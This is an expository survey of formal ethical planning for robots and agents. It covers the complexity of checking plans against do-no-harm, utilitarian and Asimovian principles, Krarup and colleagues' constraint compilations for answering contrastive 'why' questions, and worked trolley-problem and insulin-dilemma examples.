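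The proof for do-no-harm turns a famously hard logic puzzle into a plan. Each of several actions switches one variable on, so choosing which actions to leave out amounts to choosing a setting for all the switches. The harm disappears only if the setting satisfies a given logical formula, and finding such a setting is the puzzle. (The printed construction has a slip: one action sets the harmful value where it should set the harmless one. The result does not depend on it.)

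Judging a plan by utilitarianism or the Asimovian principle is PSPACE-complete, which experts believe is harder still. Problems in this class need a moderate amount of memory but may take an enormous amount of time. These two principles are hard to apply because they compare the plan with everything else the agent could have done. A model with 30 true-or-false variables has over a billion possible states, and the shortest sequence of actions leading to a better one may be too long to write down.

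The proof for utilitarianism starts with any planning problem and adds two facts worth 1 each, with everything else worth 0. One new action makes the first fact true at any time. Another makes the second fact true, but only in a state that satisfies the original goal. A plan consisting of only the first new action ends in a state worth 1. This plan is impermissible exactly when the agent could have reached a state worth 2, which is possible exactly when the original problem has a solution. Judging this one-step plan is therefore as hard as planning.

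These are worst cases, and many practical models are easier, but the results suggest where checking a plan will be hard. Short plans are easy to check for do-no-harm, because the number of subsets depends on the plan's length. The utilitarian check can be hard even for a short plan, because the size of the model matters. With the 2022 test of causation, the do-no-harm check becomes as easy as the deontological one, requiring only one pass through the plan and a look at the final state. Lindner and colleagues describe a procedure for the Asimovian principle that uses an ordinary planner. For each bad fact at the end, the planner searches for a plan that avoids it. If it finds one, the original plan is impermissible.

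### Other ways to formalise the ethics of plans

Researchers have turned other principles besides these six into formal tests. Lindner and Martin Mose Bentzen, for example, formalised Kant's rule that one must never treat a person merely as a means, although they report that the result for one of Kant's own cases was unsatisfactory. Other researchers have departed further from the Freiburg approach, which gives yes-or-no verdicts, evaluates outcomes only at the end of the plan and assumes that actions never fail.

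A system can rank plans instead of dividing them into permissible and impermissible ones. The prototype by Zhong and colleagues uses PDDL-Ethical, a language that Jedwabny presented in 2022. In related work, according to Kolker and colleagues, Jedwabny and two co-authors derive an order of plans from a ranking of ethical rules. Such an order can place a plan with one small lie above a plan with three, while deontology forbids both. But the top-ranked plan may still be one that nobody should carry out.

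Temporal logic, a language with operators such as "always" and "eventually", can describe what happens during a plan as well as how it ends. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) combines it with a priority ranking of values. A rule such as "Frank is never woken" can then be listed directly as a value, whereas Lindner and colleagues would need an extra fact to record the harm in the final state.

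*Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values*, a later paper by Grandi, Lorini and Parker, extends this to several agents. It describes a childcare robot that shares out toys between two children, Adam and Beth. The two most important values are that Adam has at least one toy at the end and that Beth does. Next comes property, which means that nobody ever takes a toy from someone else. Last comes equality, which means that both children end up with the same number of toys. Property restricts actions throughout the plan, while the other values describe its end, so the same list can hold rules about both conduct and outcomes.

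With two toys, the robot can give one to each child and satisfy every value. With only one, the best plan is to give it to one of the children, which satisfies property and one of the two most important values but violates equality. If equality and the children's basic needs swap places in the ranking, the robot should keep the toy. The framework offers two ways of comparing plans. Under the first, one plan is better than another only if, at the first level where they differ, it satisfies every value the other plan does and at least one more. By this method, giving the toy to Adam and giving it to Beth are incomparable. The second method counts the satisfied values at each level, so the two plans tie.

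When the robot does not know what the other agents will do, it can compare plans by their best outcomes, their worst outcomes or the blame it might incur. Comparing two plans for a single agent takes polynomial time, but testing whether any better plan exists is PSPACE-complete, as is the utilitarian check. A contrastive question provides two plans to compare, so a method like this could show which values distinguish them without examining every other plan.

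None of this allows for actions that sometimes fail. To model these, researchers usually use a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to various states with given probabilities. Its solution is a policy, which specifies what the agent does in each state it might reach. Kolker and colleagues describe a framework by Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein for ethically compliant systems, in which the agent maximises its expected reward for an ordinary task subject to one moral principle. The agent may not violate the principle even for a large reward, but there may be no policy that satisfies it. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also separate the task from the moral rule, which they write in a logic of obligation. Their method improves a policy step by step until it reaches a local maximum, so there may be a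 better policy that also obeys the rule.

### Planning when outcomes and moral theories are uncertain

Kolker and colleagues deal at once with uncertainty about what an action will lead to and about which moral theory is right. Their example is an old dilemma about Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but he has no permission to enter her house and take it.

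In the simple version, Hal's next delivery is two hours away. He dies with probability 0.6 in each hour he waits, so his chance of surviving until it arrives is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If he takes Carla's insulin, both live with probability 0.6, only Hal dies with probability 0.15, only Carla dies with probability 0.15, and both die with probability 0.1. With each death valued at −10, the expected value is −5 for stealing and −8.4 for waiting. Under a theory that maximises expected utility, Hal should steal, but under one that forbids any chance of breaking the law, he should wait.

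The people responsible for the system can rank the theories. If one ranks above the other, the planner follows it. If they rank equally, the planner uses a procedure based on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's idea of hypothetical retrospection, which involves imagining looking back on the decision from each possible outcome and asking whether there would be grounds for regret. Kolker and colleagues illustrate this with a company that can either make a beauty product or research a drug with a 50 per cent chance of saving lives. If the research fails, the company has nothing to regret, because it took a reasonable risk. If it makes the beauty product, it can regret missing the chance to save lives.

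The formal version treats every possible course of events under a policy as an argument for that policy. An argument for another policy attacks it if, by some moral theory, the other course of events turned out better and the other policy was also the better choice beforehand. A policy's non-acceptability is the number of attacks on each of its possible courses of events, weighted by that course's probability and summed. The planner chooses the policy with the lowest non-acceptability.

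If the only policies are waiting and stealing at once, and we judge them by utility alone, waiting scores 0.84. This is because whenever Hal dies waiting, he could have chosen to steal, which had the better expected outcome, and both people might have lived. Stealing scores 0, even though both could die, because waiting had the worse expected outcome.

Kolker and colleagues tested a longer version with 10-minute steps, a risk of arrest and the option of leaving Carla money. When Hal's and Carla's welfare ranked equally, the planner chose stealing, with a non-acceptability score of 0.109. When Carla's welfare came first, Hal had to stay at home. With an absolute rule against stealing added at the same rank as both people's welfare, the planner still chose stealing, but the score rose to 0.237. With a rule that accepts stealing if Hal pays, Hal left as much money as he could and the score was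 0.147. This last run also ranked Carla's welfare below Hal's, so the lower score is not due to the new rule alone.

The framework can also handle goals unrelated to morality. An investment system with a duty to give to charity might keep donating until the firm went bankrupt, so the model includes a budget that limits how much the agent may spend before it reaches its goal.

The trolley model's numerical utility function is only one option. Kolker and colleagues object to reducing all outcomes to a single number: if an injury is worth −10 and a death −100, ten injuries are as bad as a death, which few people would accept. The same objection applies to the sums that Lindner and colleagues use. Ranking a theory about deaths above one about injuries would avoid equating a death with some number of injuries, but then no number of injuries could outweigh even a small additional risk of death.

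This flexibility can require a lot of computation, because a policy can have exponentially many possible courses of events and the procedure compares the arguments from all of them. The insulin problem has only 286 combinations of state and time, and the planner solved each variant in under a tenth of a second on a laptop. Kolker and colleagues recommend the current algorithm only for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny. They also think it could be suited to explanation, because every choice is based on arguments that an inquiry could reproduce.

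## Turning the why-question into a planning constraint

An ethical principle can be used to evaluate any plan, but answering a contrastive question requires a second plan to compare with the first. To produce one, the system has to turn the user's question into a condition the planner can use. In their 2021 work on model restrictions, Krarup and colleagues used the 168 questions from their user study to find out which conditions people would need.

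### What people ask about a plan

The 15 participants were aged 21 to 39, had no background in planning and received £10 each. They watched three short animations of plans. In one, a family of five crosses a river, with some restrictions on sailing the boat. In another, trucks and aeroplanes deliver six packages, and in the last a robot puts objects into position on a grid. The participants replayed each animation until they ran out of questions, noting the moment that prompted each one. Krarup and colleagues then sorted the questions by what the user wanted to know:

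| Question | Number |
|---|---|
| Why does the plan contain action A, rather than leaving it out? | 75 |
| Why does the plan use A at this point, rather than B? | 35 |
| Why does the plan leave out A, rather than containing it? | 17 |
| Why does A come before (or after) B, rather than the other way round? | 10 |
| Why does A happen outside a certain period, rather than only within it? | 6 |
| Why does A happen at this time, rather than at least so much earlier or later? | 6 |
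| Why does A not happen within a certain period, rather than happening then? | 2 |
| None of these | 17 |

The seven contrastive types cover 151 questions, or 89.9 per cent. The other 17 consist of the 11 "how" and "what" questions and six why-questions about other matters, such as why a square in the animation changed colour.

For the second and third animations, the researchers told participants to ask only about decisions or actions in the plan, which invites why-questions. This restriction probably made little difference, because participants could ask anything about the first animation, and 65 of their 67 questions were still why-questions.

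It is less certain how many of the questions were contrastive. Only 35 named another action that the participant had expected. One person asked why the Son had swapped places with the Fisherman and added that the Fisherman should have picked up the Daughter. Most of the others asked why an action was in the plan or why it was missing, and the researchers could read these as contrasting what the plan did with the opposite. That reading is reasonable, but a system that receives such a question has to guess what the user would have preferred.

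None of the three animations raises a moral issue either. People troubled by a plan might ask more about its consequences and less about its actions.

### The constraint operator

A constraint, written φ, is a condition that a plan either satisfies or does not, such as "the plan contains *pull*". The constraint operator × combines a planning model Π with a constraint to give a restricted model, Π × φ. Krarup and colleagues define it by one requirement: any plan for the restricted model must be a plan for the original model that also satisfies φ. If ρ(Π) stands for the set of all plans for Π, this means

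ρ(Π × φ) ⊆ {π ∈ ρ(Π) : π satisfies φ}.

The relation holds in one direction only. The restricted model may lose some plans that satisfy the constraint, and even a model with no plans would meet the definition. So if the planner finds no plan, the user's suggestion may still be possible, unless the encoding keeps every plan that satisfies the constraint.

The usual languages for planning models can only express what must be true at the end of a plan. They have no direct way to require that a plan contain an action, avoid it or put it before another, so these constraints need an encoding. The encoding adds variables that record what the plan has done so far and mentions them in the goal.

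### Encoding the constraints

The warehouse from the 2021 work shows how this goes. Two robots, Tom and Jerry, have to move two pallets, and the original plan takes 20.0 time units. Suppose the user asks why Tom doesn't load the second pallet, since he drives right up to it. Call this action a. To force it into the plan, the compilation makes three changes:

1. It adds a variable, *has_done_a*, which is false at the start.
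2. It gives a one more effect, which makes *has_done_a* true.
3. It adds *has_done_a* to the goal.

Nothing else makes the variable true, so the planner can reach the goal only by using a. In the alternative plan, Tom delivers the second pallet and the job takes 23.5 time units.

To exclude an action *a*, the compilation adds a variable *not_done_a*, which starts true and must be true at the end for the goal to be met. The action *a* makes it false, and no action can make it true again, so a plan that uses *a* even once cannot reach the goal. In the warehouse example, Tom drives on to another location after preparing the last shelf, for no obvious reason. Without that drive, the plan again takes 23.5 time units, because Tom stays where Jerry needs to deliver the pallet.

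In a model as small as the trolley problem, one could delete the unwanted action. But the warehouse model describes actions by templates, such as "a robot drives from one location to another", and deleting that template would prevent all driving.

Replacing an action at a given point needs no new variables. The system runs the original plan up to the action in question, carries out b instead, and makes the resulting state the initial state of a new model. The planner then looks for a way to reach the goal from there. The alternative plan is

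⟨a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁, b, a′₁, …, a′ₘ⟩,

where the actions before b come from the original plan and those after it are new. (If some actions take time and are still running, the new model also schedules their remaining effects.)

In one example from Krarup and colleagues, the user asks why Tom prepares a shelf rather than loading the pallet beside him. If Tom loaded the pallet at that point, both robots would be carrying pallets and no shelf would be ready to receive one. A robot can't prepare a shelf while carrying a pallet, so the planner finds no plan. But "There is no way to do this" is true only of loading the pallet at that moment, because the 23.5-unit plan above includes the same action after Tom has prepared the shelves.

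The replacement encoding also still allows the planner to use the original action later. A user who wants a plan that contains b but never a can combine the constraints for including b and excluding a, as Krarup and colleagues suggest.

To make action *a* come before action *b*, the compilation bans the original versions of both and adds a new version of each. The new *a* makes the variable *traversed_ab* true, and the new *b* has this variable as a precondition. Another variable, *ordered_ab*, is true from the start and ties the new versions to the particular robots, pallets and shelves that the user named. This constraint doesn't require either action to occur. When the user asked for Jerry's two deliveries in the opposite order, the planner had Tom make one of them, and the plan took 27.5 time units. To have Jerry make both deliveries, the user has to add an inclusion constraint for each.

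The other three types of question concern timing. Their encodings give the action a precondition that is true only during the chosen period. These questions matter little for the ethical system, in which actions take no time.

An included action may also contribute nothing to the goals. When the plan had to include Tom preparing an unneeded shelf, the planner added a detour at the beginning and then continued as before. Krarup and colleagues tried a stronger encoding, which requires a chain of effects from the requested action to one of the goals. The planner satisfied this requirement by having Tom put a pallet down on the extra shelf and pick it up again, and the plan grew to 29.0 time units. The researchers leave a proper solution to future work.

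### Encoding "Why refrain rather than pull?"

Suppose the planner tells the railway conductor to refrain, and he asks why he should refrain rather than pull the lever. According to *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, the system derives from this question the constraint that the lever is pulled. (It adds the chosen ethical principle as a further constraint, which is a separate step.)

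The inclusion encoding adds a variable *did_pull*, makes it an effect of *pull* and puts it in the goal. The plan "pull" satisfies the new goal, but so do "refrain, then pull" and "pull, then refrain", because neither action has a precondition. A planner that always returned a shortest plan would return "pull". Many planners don't guarantee this, and on hard problems they often return a plan that is valid but not shortest.

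All three plans end in the same state, with the five alive and the one man doomed, so utilitarianism gives all three the same verdict, and so does do-no-harm. Deontology may give them different verdicts, because it evaluates every action. If the modeller had given *refrain* a value of −1, "pull" would be permissible and "refrain, then pull" would be impermissible. The conductor would then learn that his suggestion was wrong because refraining is bad, although refraining was what he wanted to leave out. In Frank's case, the same mistake would produce a plan in which the robot begs him and then lies to him anyway. Krarup and colleagues avoid this in their 2020 example, where the question forces the begging and rules out the lie.

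The conductor's question needs both parts as well. With the exclusion of *refrain* added, the restricted model looks like this:

| Part of the model | Original | Added by the question |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | *5willdie*, *1willdie*, *done* | *did_pull*, *not_refrained* |
| Initial state | *5willdie* true, the others false | *did_pull* false, *not_refrained* true |
| Effects of *pull* | *5willdie* false, *1willdie* true, *done* true | *did_pull* true |
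| Effects of *refrain* | *done* true | *not_refrained* false |
| Goal | *done* true | *did_pull* true, *not_refrained* true |

In every remaining plan, the conductor pulls the lever, once or several times in a row. Excluding *refrain* would have been enough in this model, since *pull* is the only other action that makes *done* true. If the modeller added a third option, such as radioing the signal box, excluding *refrain* would no longer be enough, because the planner could return a plan in which nobody pulls the lever, even though the question was about pulling it.

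The two new variables also need moral values, because the utility function covers every fact. These values should all be 0. Otherwise the bookkeeping would change the value of the final state, which could change the utilitarian verdict.

### What the constraints cost

A constraint can make planning slower, because fewer plans satisfy it, or faster, because it eliminates unpromising parts of the search. Krarup and colleagues measured the effect with the POPF planner on 12 standard test problems about scheduling a space-station crew, stacking crates and running lifts. For each problem they generated ten random questions of each of the seven types, 840 in all, and usually gave the planner three minutes per question.

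The median increase in the time to a first plan was below 4 seconds for every problem, and for one problem the median change was a saving of about a minute. The largest changes were both on a crate-stacking problem that had originally taken about 245 seconds, where excluding an action added 117 seconds in one case and replacing an action saved 245 seconds in another. Replacing an action tends to be fast because the first part of the plan is already fixed. On the harder problems, some constraints even led to better plans than the original.

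In 86 of the 840 cases, the planner found no plan in the time allowed. These cases have no planning time to report, so the medians somewhat understate the time the questions required. Questions that excluded an action failed most often, in 30 of 120 cases. Twenty of those failures came from the two smallest space-station problems, where every such question failed. One of the original plans there had only 12 actions, and some of them may have been indispensable, but the planner ran out of time without proving that no plan existed.

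This is awkward for moral questions, because "Why did the robot lie, rather than not lie?" is a question about excluding an action, the most common type in the study. If the planner finds no plan without the lie in three minutes, the lie may have been unavoidable, or the planner may have needed more time. The system should report to the moderator whether it proved that no such plan exists or only ran out of time.

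Krarup and colleagues also conclude that added constraints do not hinder planning more on harder problems. As evidence that planning times for easy and hard problems were equal, they cite a statistical test with p < 0.05. A value that low normally indicates a difference, so the conclusion needs better support.

A second experiment applied up to 12 random questions cumulatively to each problem, leaving out the replacement type and allowing five minutes of planning time for each step. Of 30 problems, 20 still had a plan after all 12 questions. Only three had failed by the fifth question, and users in a later study asked roughly five questions. The failures seemed to come more from a single awkward constraint than from the number of constraints, which is encouraging for questions like the conductor's that need two.

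### Questions that do not fit

The method assumes that the user and the planner use the same names for actions, objects and properties. The user's understanding of what the actions do can differ from the planning model, but the alternative plan will follow the model.

The ethical system also accepts only questions about whether the plan includes an action, excludes it or puts it before another. Most people would probably first ask the conductor, "Why did you let five people die?", which has none of these forms. The constraint operator could still handle this question by adding "*5willdie* is false" to the goal, and every plan for the new model would still be a plan for the old one. A longer list of question types could therefore close this gap.

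No constraint on plans can answer a question about values, such as why the one man's death counts for only −1, because such a question is not a request for a different plan.

Questions about purpose fall somewhere in between. "Why use A rather than B to achieve P?" requires a plan in which B helps to bring about P, and Krarup and colleagues regard this as much harder to enforce than simply including B and excluding A.

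### From everyday language to a formal question

In the 2021 software, users pick a type of question from a menu and fill in the action. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) also has users select their questions in a web interface. It covers plans that combine separate actions with continuous change, such as a draining battery. Menus make misunderstandings unlikely, but users have to find the right action under the name the modeller gave it.

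Large language models offer a way round this. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) uses them to translate between a user and a planning system, while conventional algorithms do the planning and compute the explanations. Users plan a parent's afternoon that is too short for everything. When a user types a question, one language model classifies it as one of six types, such as "Why is this goal not satisfied?" and "Can this goal be satisfied?", and matches the user's words to goals already defined in the system. For example, it treats "Do I have the time to buy shoes" as asking whether the plan can include the shopping goal. If no existing goal fits, another language model writes a new one in temporal logic. It would turn "never bring kids shopping" into □¬at(kid, store), where □ means "always".

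Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 randomly chosen questions by hand and found that the translator got both the type and the goals right in 91. Most of the errors were misrouted questions, where the translator requested an unnecessary clarification or treated a new question as a follow-up that required no new computation. The user then typically had to ask again, which is less harmful than receiving a confident answer to the wrong question.

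With a sample of 100, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 84 to 95 per cent. It may be lower for questions that users word themselves. Users picked 61.7 per cent of the 1,679 questions asked through this interface from suggestions written by another copy of the same language model. Any of these in the sample were presumably easier to translate. The model was GPT-4.1-mini, a small 2025 model, so newer models may well do better.

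The figure does not apply directly to questions about the ethics of a plan, because the questions in this study were about goals, not actions. Matching a phrase to a known list of actions is a similar task, but the researchers did not measure an error rate for writing new formulas, because they switched that step off so that every participant would work on the same problem.

The suggestions were included because typing freely was difficult too. In a pilot study, lay users often struggled to think of questions and asked only a narrow range of them.

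With moral questions, the most likely problem is that the user doesn't state which alternative they have in mind. "Why did the robot lie to Frank?" has at least two readings, and a language model can turn either into a well-formed constraint. A simple safeguard would be to show the user the constraint in plain words, such as "a plan in which the robot begs Frank and never lies to him", and run the planner only after the user agrees.

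## Generating the alternative plan under an ethical principle

The constraint from the user's question makes sure that the alternative plan follows their suggestion, but the plan may still be unethical for an unrelated reason. In the 2020 version of the system, Krarup and colleagues let the planner return any plan that follows the suggestion, and the system judges the plan afterwards. This can mislead the user, because there may be several ways to follow a suggestion. Suppose somebody asks why Frank's robot tidies the kitchen rather than fetching his medicine. The robot could buy the medicine at a pharmacy or take it from a neighbour. If the neighbour is closer, the planner will probably choose the theft, and the user will read that the suggestion leads to an impermissible plan, even though the robot could have bought the medicine.

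*Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* adds the chosen principle as a second constraint, so that the planner first looks for a permissible way to follow the suggestion. It uses the same constraint operator as for the user's question. For a planning model Π and a principle e, the restricted model Π × e should have only plans that e permits. The paper defines one such compilation for each of deontology, do-no-harm and utilitarianism.

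### Deontology

The compilation for deontology deletes every action with a negative moral value and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. In the trolley model, *pull* and *refrain* both have a moral value of 0, so neither is deleted and both plans remain available. If the modeller sets the value of *pull* to −1, only *refrain* remains. If both values are −1, the conductor has no actions left and cannot reach the goal, since *done* is false at the start.

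This takes one pass through the list of actions, makes the model smaller and keeps every permissible plan. It also prevents some misleading alternatives. For example, when *refrain* has a value of −1, a conductor who asks about pulling the lever can no longer get the plan "refrain, then pull".

### Do-no-harm

Do-no-harm allows a bad fact to hold at the end as long as no action in the plan produced it. The compilation therefore has to record where each harm came from:

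1. For every variable *p* that is bad when true, it adds a marker *produced_p*, which is false at the start.
2. Every action that has *p* as an effect now also makes *produced_p* true.
3. Every action that makes *p* false now also makes *produced_p* false.
4. For every such *p*, the goal now also requires ¬*p* ∨ ¬*produced_p*, which means that either the harm is absent or the plan did not produce it.

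The trolley model has two bad variables, *5willdie* and *1willdie*, so it gets two markers. They have these values after each of the one-action plans:

| | After *pull* | After *refrain* |
|---|---|---|
| *5willdie* | false | true |
| *produced_5willdie* | false | false |
| *1willdie* | true | false |
| *produced_1willdie* | true | false |
| New goal reached? | no | yes |

Refraining reaches the goal even though five people will die, because they were in danger from the start and no action caused it. Any plan that includes *pull* fails, however long it is, because pulling means the one man will die (*1willdie*) and no later action can make that false again.

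The "or" in the goal could be a practical obstacle, since Krarup and colleagues (2021) mention that most planners for the language they use do not accept such goals. But the "or" is unnecessary here. If *produced_p* is true at the end, the last action that affected *p* made it true, so *p* must also be true. The goal can therefore simply require every marker to be false.

A more serious gap is that the compilation creates markers only for variables that are bad when true. The paper's definition of do-no-harm covers every bad fact, including the negation of a variable. Suppose a model has a variable *locked* for Frank's front door, and ¬*locked* has a value of −2. The robot unlocks the door, fetches the newspaper and leaves the door unlocked. The definition forbids this plan, but the compilation would accept it because it has no marker for the unlocked door.

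The modeller can fix this by adding a variable *unlocked*, which every action keeps opposite to *locked*. The modeller should then move the value of −2 to the new variable, so that a utilitarian sum doesn't count the same harm twice. The trolley model doesn't need this fix because it represents both harms with variables that are true when somebody will die.

### Utilitarianism

Utilitarianism is harder to compile, because the actions in a plan do not show whether a better end state was within reach. The compilation has to find the best reachable state, which it does by running the planner repeatedly:

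1. List every possible state of the model.
2. Choose the state with the highest total moral value. If several are equally good, choose one that satisfies the original goal if possible.
3. Make this state the new goal and run the planner.
4. If the planner finds no plan, cross the state off the list and return to step 2.
5. If it finds a plan and the state satisfies the original goal, return the model with the new goal.
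6. If it finds a plan but the state does not satisfy the original goal, report that no permissible plan exists.

The last step covers cases in which the agent could achieve the best outcome only by giving up its goal.

With three true-or-false variables, the trolley model has eight candidate states:

| Order | Will the five die? | Will the one die? | Choice made? | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
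| 1 | no | no | yes | 6 | no plan |
| 2 | no | no | no | 6 | no plan |
| 3 | no | yes | yes | 4 | plan found: *pull* |
| 4 | no | yes | no | 4 | not tried |
| 5 | yes | no | yes | −4 | not tried |
| 6 | yes | no | no | −4 | not tried |
| 7 | yes | yes | yes | −6 | not tried |
| 8 | yes | yes | no | −6 | not tried |

The planner fails on the first two calls because only *pull* saves the five, and it also kills the one man. On the third call, it finds the plan *pull*. The resulting state satisfies the original goal, so the algorithm stops. The restricted model's goal is that the five live, the one man dies and the choice is made.

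Anyone who programs the algorithm exactly as the paper prints it will get a different result. Two lines near the end of the loop are in the wrong order, and swapping them fixes the error. As printed, they make the program build the next planning problem before it chooses the next state. From then on, the planner works on one state while the program checks the original goal against the state after it. In the trolley model, the planner finds "pull" for the third state on its fourth call, but by then the program is checking the fourth state, in which the choice has not been made. The program therefore reports that no permissible plan exists.

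The paper also writes each candidate as a set of variables, which a programmer has to turn into a complete state. In the first candidate, only *done* is true. If the planner's goal were just "*done* is true", without the requirement that nobody will die, *refrain* would satisfy it and the algorithm would return the worse plan.

### The cost of listing every state

A model with n true-or-false variables has 2ⁿ candidate states, or 1,024 for 10 variables and 1,048,576 for 20. The algorithm may find a plan early in the list, but every call before that requires the planner to prove that a state is unreachable, which can take much longer than finding a plan. If a programmer treats a call that times out as a failure, the algorithm may skip the best reachable state and return a plan that leads to a worse one.

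Bookkeeping variables lengthen the list of candidate states. The conductor's question "Why refrain rather than pull?" adds *did_pull* and *not_refrained* to the model, which then has 32 candidate states. Eight of them are worth 6 but unreachable, so the planner needs nine calls instead of three to find "pull".

Much of this work is avoidable, because variables with no moral value cannot affect which state is best. The program could list only the combinations of morally relevant facts, four in the trolley model, and leave all other variables open. For each combination, it would first search for a plan that also reaches the original goal. If there is none, it would search again without requiring that goal. A household robot may have hundreds of variables for the positions of cups and chairs, so this would greatly shorten the list. The number of combinations would still double with each additional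 morally relevant variable.

The other two compilations need only one call to the planner. Do-no-harm adds one variable for each harm, and deontology adds none.

### What the compilations guarantee

*Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* states three propositions about the compilations, without proofs:

- **Soundness, part one:** every plan for Π × e is a plan for Π.
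- **Soundness, part two:** every plan for Π × e satisfies the principle e.
- **Weak completeness:** if Π × e has no plan, then Π has no plan that e permits.

Together, these mean that the restricted model has a plan exactly when a permissible plan exists. If the planner finds one, the user can rely on its being permissible. If the planner proves that there is none, the user knows that every plan for the original goal violates the principle. (The example of the unlocked door contradicts the second proposition, which therefore holds for do-no-harm only if the modeller describes every harm by a variable that is true when the harm is present.)

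The completeness is weak because the restricted model need not keep every permissible plan. It keeps them all under deontology and do-no-harm, but may exclude some under utilitarianism. Suppose the group of five has the same utility values as the one man, so that utilitarianism permits both pulling and refraining. The algorithm returns only one end state as the new goal. If that is the state after *pull*, the restricted model excludes *refrain*, although refraining is just as good.

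This does no harm when any permissible plan will do, but it becomes a problem when the user has a particular plan in mind. If the conductor asked about refraining, the planner would fail, and the system would wrongly answer that utilitarianism forbids it. To avoid this, the algorithm would have to try every equally good end state with the user's constraint before reporting failure.

### When the suggestion and the principle conflict

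In the paper's example, a planning system that follows do-no-harm advises the conductor to refrain from pulling the lever. He doesn't understand why the system would let five people die rather than one, so he asks why he should refrain rather than pull the lever, and selects do-no-harm as the principle. The system then looks for a plan that includes pulling the lever and satisfies do-no-harm.

No such plan exists because the user's constraint requires *pull*, which makes *produced_1willdie* true, and the goal requires this marker to be false. The system then drops the ethical constraint, keeps the user's constraint and runs the planner again. It gets the plan "pull" and can explain that pulling is impermissible because it causes the death of the one person.

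The second run also separates an unethical suggestion from an impossible one. Imagine that somebody has padlocked the lever and the conductor has no key. The first run fails, just as before, but so does the second, because the conductor cannot pull the lever at all. A system that stopped after the first run might tell him that pulling is wrong, when in fact it is impossible. The possible results are:

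| Run with the principle | Run without the principle | What the system can say |
|---|---|---|
| finds a plan | not needed | There is a permissible way to do this. |
| proves there is no plan | finds a plan | This is possible, but every way of doing it violates the principle. |
| proves there is no plan | proves there is no plan | This is impossible if the plan is to reach its goal. |
| runs out of time | finds a plan | This is possible. The plan found may be impermissible, but there may be a better one. |

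The paper describes the first two cases but does not cover what happens when the second run fails. Krarup and colleagues explicitly exclude explanations of unsolvable problems from their 2021 work. The last case will probably be common in larger models. There, the system can still judge the plan from the second run, but it should not conclude that the suggestion itself is wrong.

A plan from the second run can also cause unnecessary harm, because the planner no longer avoids any harm. In a made-up example, a user asks why the robot doesn't vacuum the living room. Vacuuming always wakes Frank, so do-no-harm forbids it. After the system drops the principle, the planner might return a plan in which the robot wakes Frank and also knocks over a vase on a shortcut. If the explanation mentions the vase, the user will reasonably reply that the robot could go around it. Dropping as few of the harm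 conditions as possible, instead of all of them, would give a plan in which the robot wakes Frank but avoids the vase.

### Why the order matters for utilitarianism

The papers don't specify whether the system should apply the user's constraint or the ethical principle first. Krarup and colleagues treat a series of questions as equivalent to one complex question, with the constraints added one after another. The order makes no difference for most constraints, because whether a plan contains an action depends only on that plan. Under deontology, a plan's permissibility depends only on its actions, and under the 2022 form of do-no-harm, only on the actions' effects and the final state. Under utilitarianism, it also depends on what else the agent could have done, which a constraint can change, so the order can matter.

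Suppose the planner has advised the conductor to pull the lever, and he asks, "Why pull the lever rather than not pull it?" The system has to exclude *pull*, which it can do in such a small model by deleting the action.

- **Exclude *pull* first, then apply utilitarianism.** Without *pull*, the only reachable states are the starting state and the state after *refrain*, both worth −4. The algorithm fails on the four better candidates, succeeds on the fifth and returns "refrain". Refraining now counts as permissible, because nothing better is possible in this model.
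- **Apply utilitarianism first, then exclude *pull*.** The principle sets the goal that the five live, the one dies and the choice is made. Without *pull*, the conductor cannot save the five, so there is no plan. The system drops the principle, gets "refrain" and judges it impermissible.

The second answer is the right one. The conductor wants to know how refraining compares with what he could actually do, and he can still pull the lever. The first order removes the better option, so refraining counts as the best of what is left. Checking the alternative plan against the original model would not reveal the mistake, because "refrain" is a valid plan there.

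The error can disappear if the system excludes the action differently. The exclusion encoding of Krarup and colleagues keeps the action in the model, so the state after *pull* is still reachable, although it no longer satisfies the goal. The algorithm finds this state before any state in which the five die and correctly reports that no permissible plan exists. Two encodings that allow exactly the same plans can therefore lead to opposite utilitarian verdicts.

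The replacement encoding does cause the problem, because it starts planning from the state that follows the new action. If the modeller has specified that the lever cannot move once the choice is made, and the user replaces *pull* with *refrain*, the five can no longer be saved, so refraining would again count as the best option. The 2022 system does not offer replacement questions, but they were the second most common type in the user study on plans, so a later version might well include them.

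It is safest to base every verdict on the original model. Lindner and colleagues define utilitarianism as a comparison with all reachable states, and the relevant states are those the agent could reach in its actual situation, before anyone asked a hypothetical question. The system can search the original model once, store the best value it finds (4 in this case), and compare the value of each later alternative's final state with it, instead of repeating the search for each question. Verdicts under the Asimovian principle should also use the original model, because that principle too depends on what other plans could have achieved.

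The one exception is when the conductor tells the system that the lever really is stuck. He is then correcting the model, not asking about a hypothetical plan. Pulling is no longer an option, so refraining is the best he can do. A user interface would need to distinguish "suppose the plan did not use the lever" from "the lever does not work", although both may change the planning model in the same way.

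### Searching with a moral cost

Compilation leaves the planner unchanged, but it relies on the simpler test of causation, which misses harm that comes about through timed events. In *Moral Planning*, a student project that Lindner and Mattmüller supervised in Freiburg, Benninger (2018) instead modified the search inside a planner so that it could apply the stricter version of do-no-harm. This version tests whether the harm would have disappeared if the agent had left out any of its actions.

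The search is based on A*, a standard method that keeps a list of states and always continues from the most promising one. It ranks each state n by

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the cost of the actions so far and h(n) is an estimate of the cost still to come. Benninger adds a penalty for avoidable harm:

f(n) = g(n) + ω · g_moral(n) + h(n).

To calculate g_moral, the program goes through every partial plan, meaning the plan so far with some actions replaced by waiting. For each one, it counts the bad facts in the current state that the partial plan would have avoided, and it takes the highest count. The weight ω determines how strongly the search avoids states with avoidable bad facts. The search can't discard these states altogether, because a later action might undo the harm.

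When the search reaches the goal, the program checks the finished plan against do-no-harm and rejects it if any partial plan would have avoided a harm. The penalty therefore affects how soon the search finds a plan, and sometimes the plan's length, but not whether the program accepts an impermissible plan. The prototype by Zhong and colleagues also uses the Fast Downward planner and turns ethical rules into penalties, but it has no such final check.

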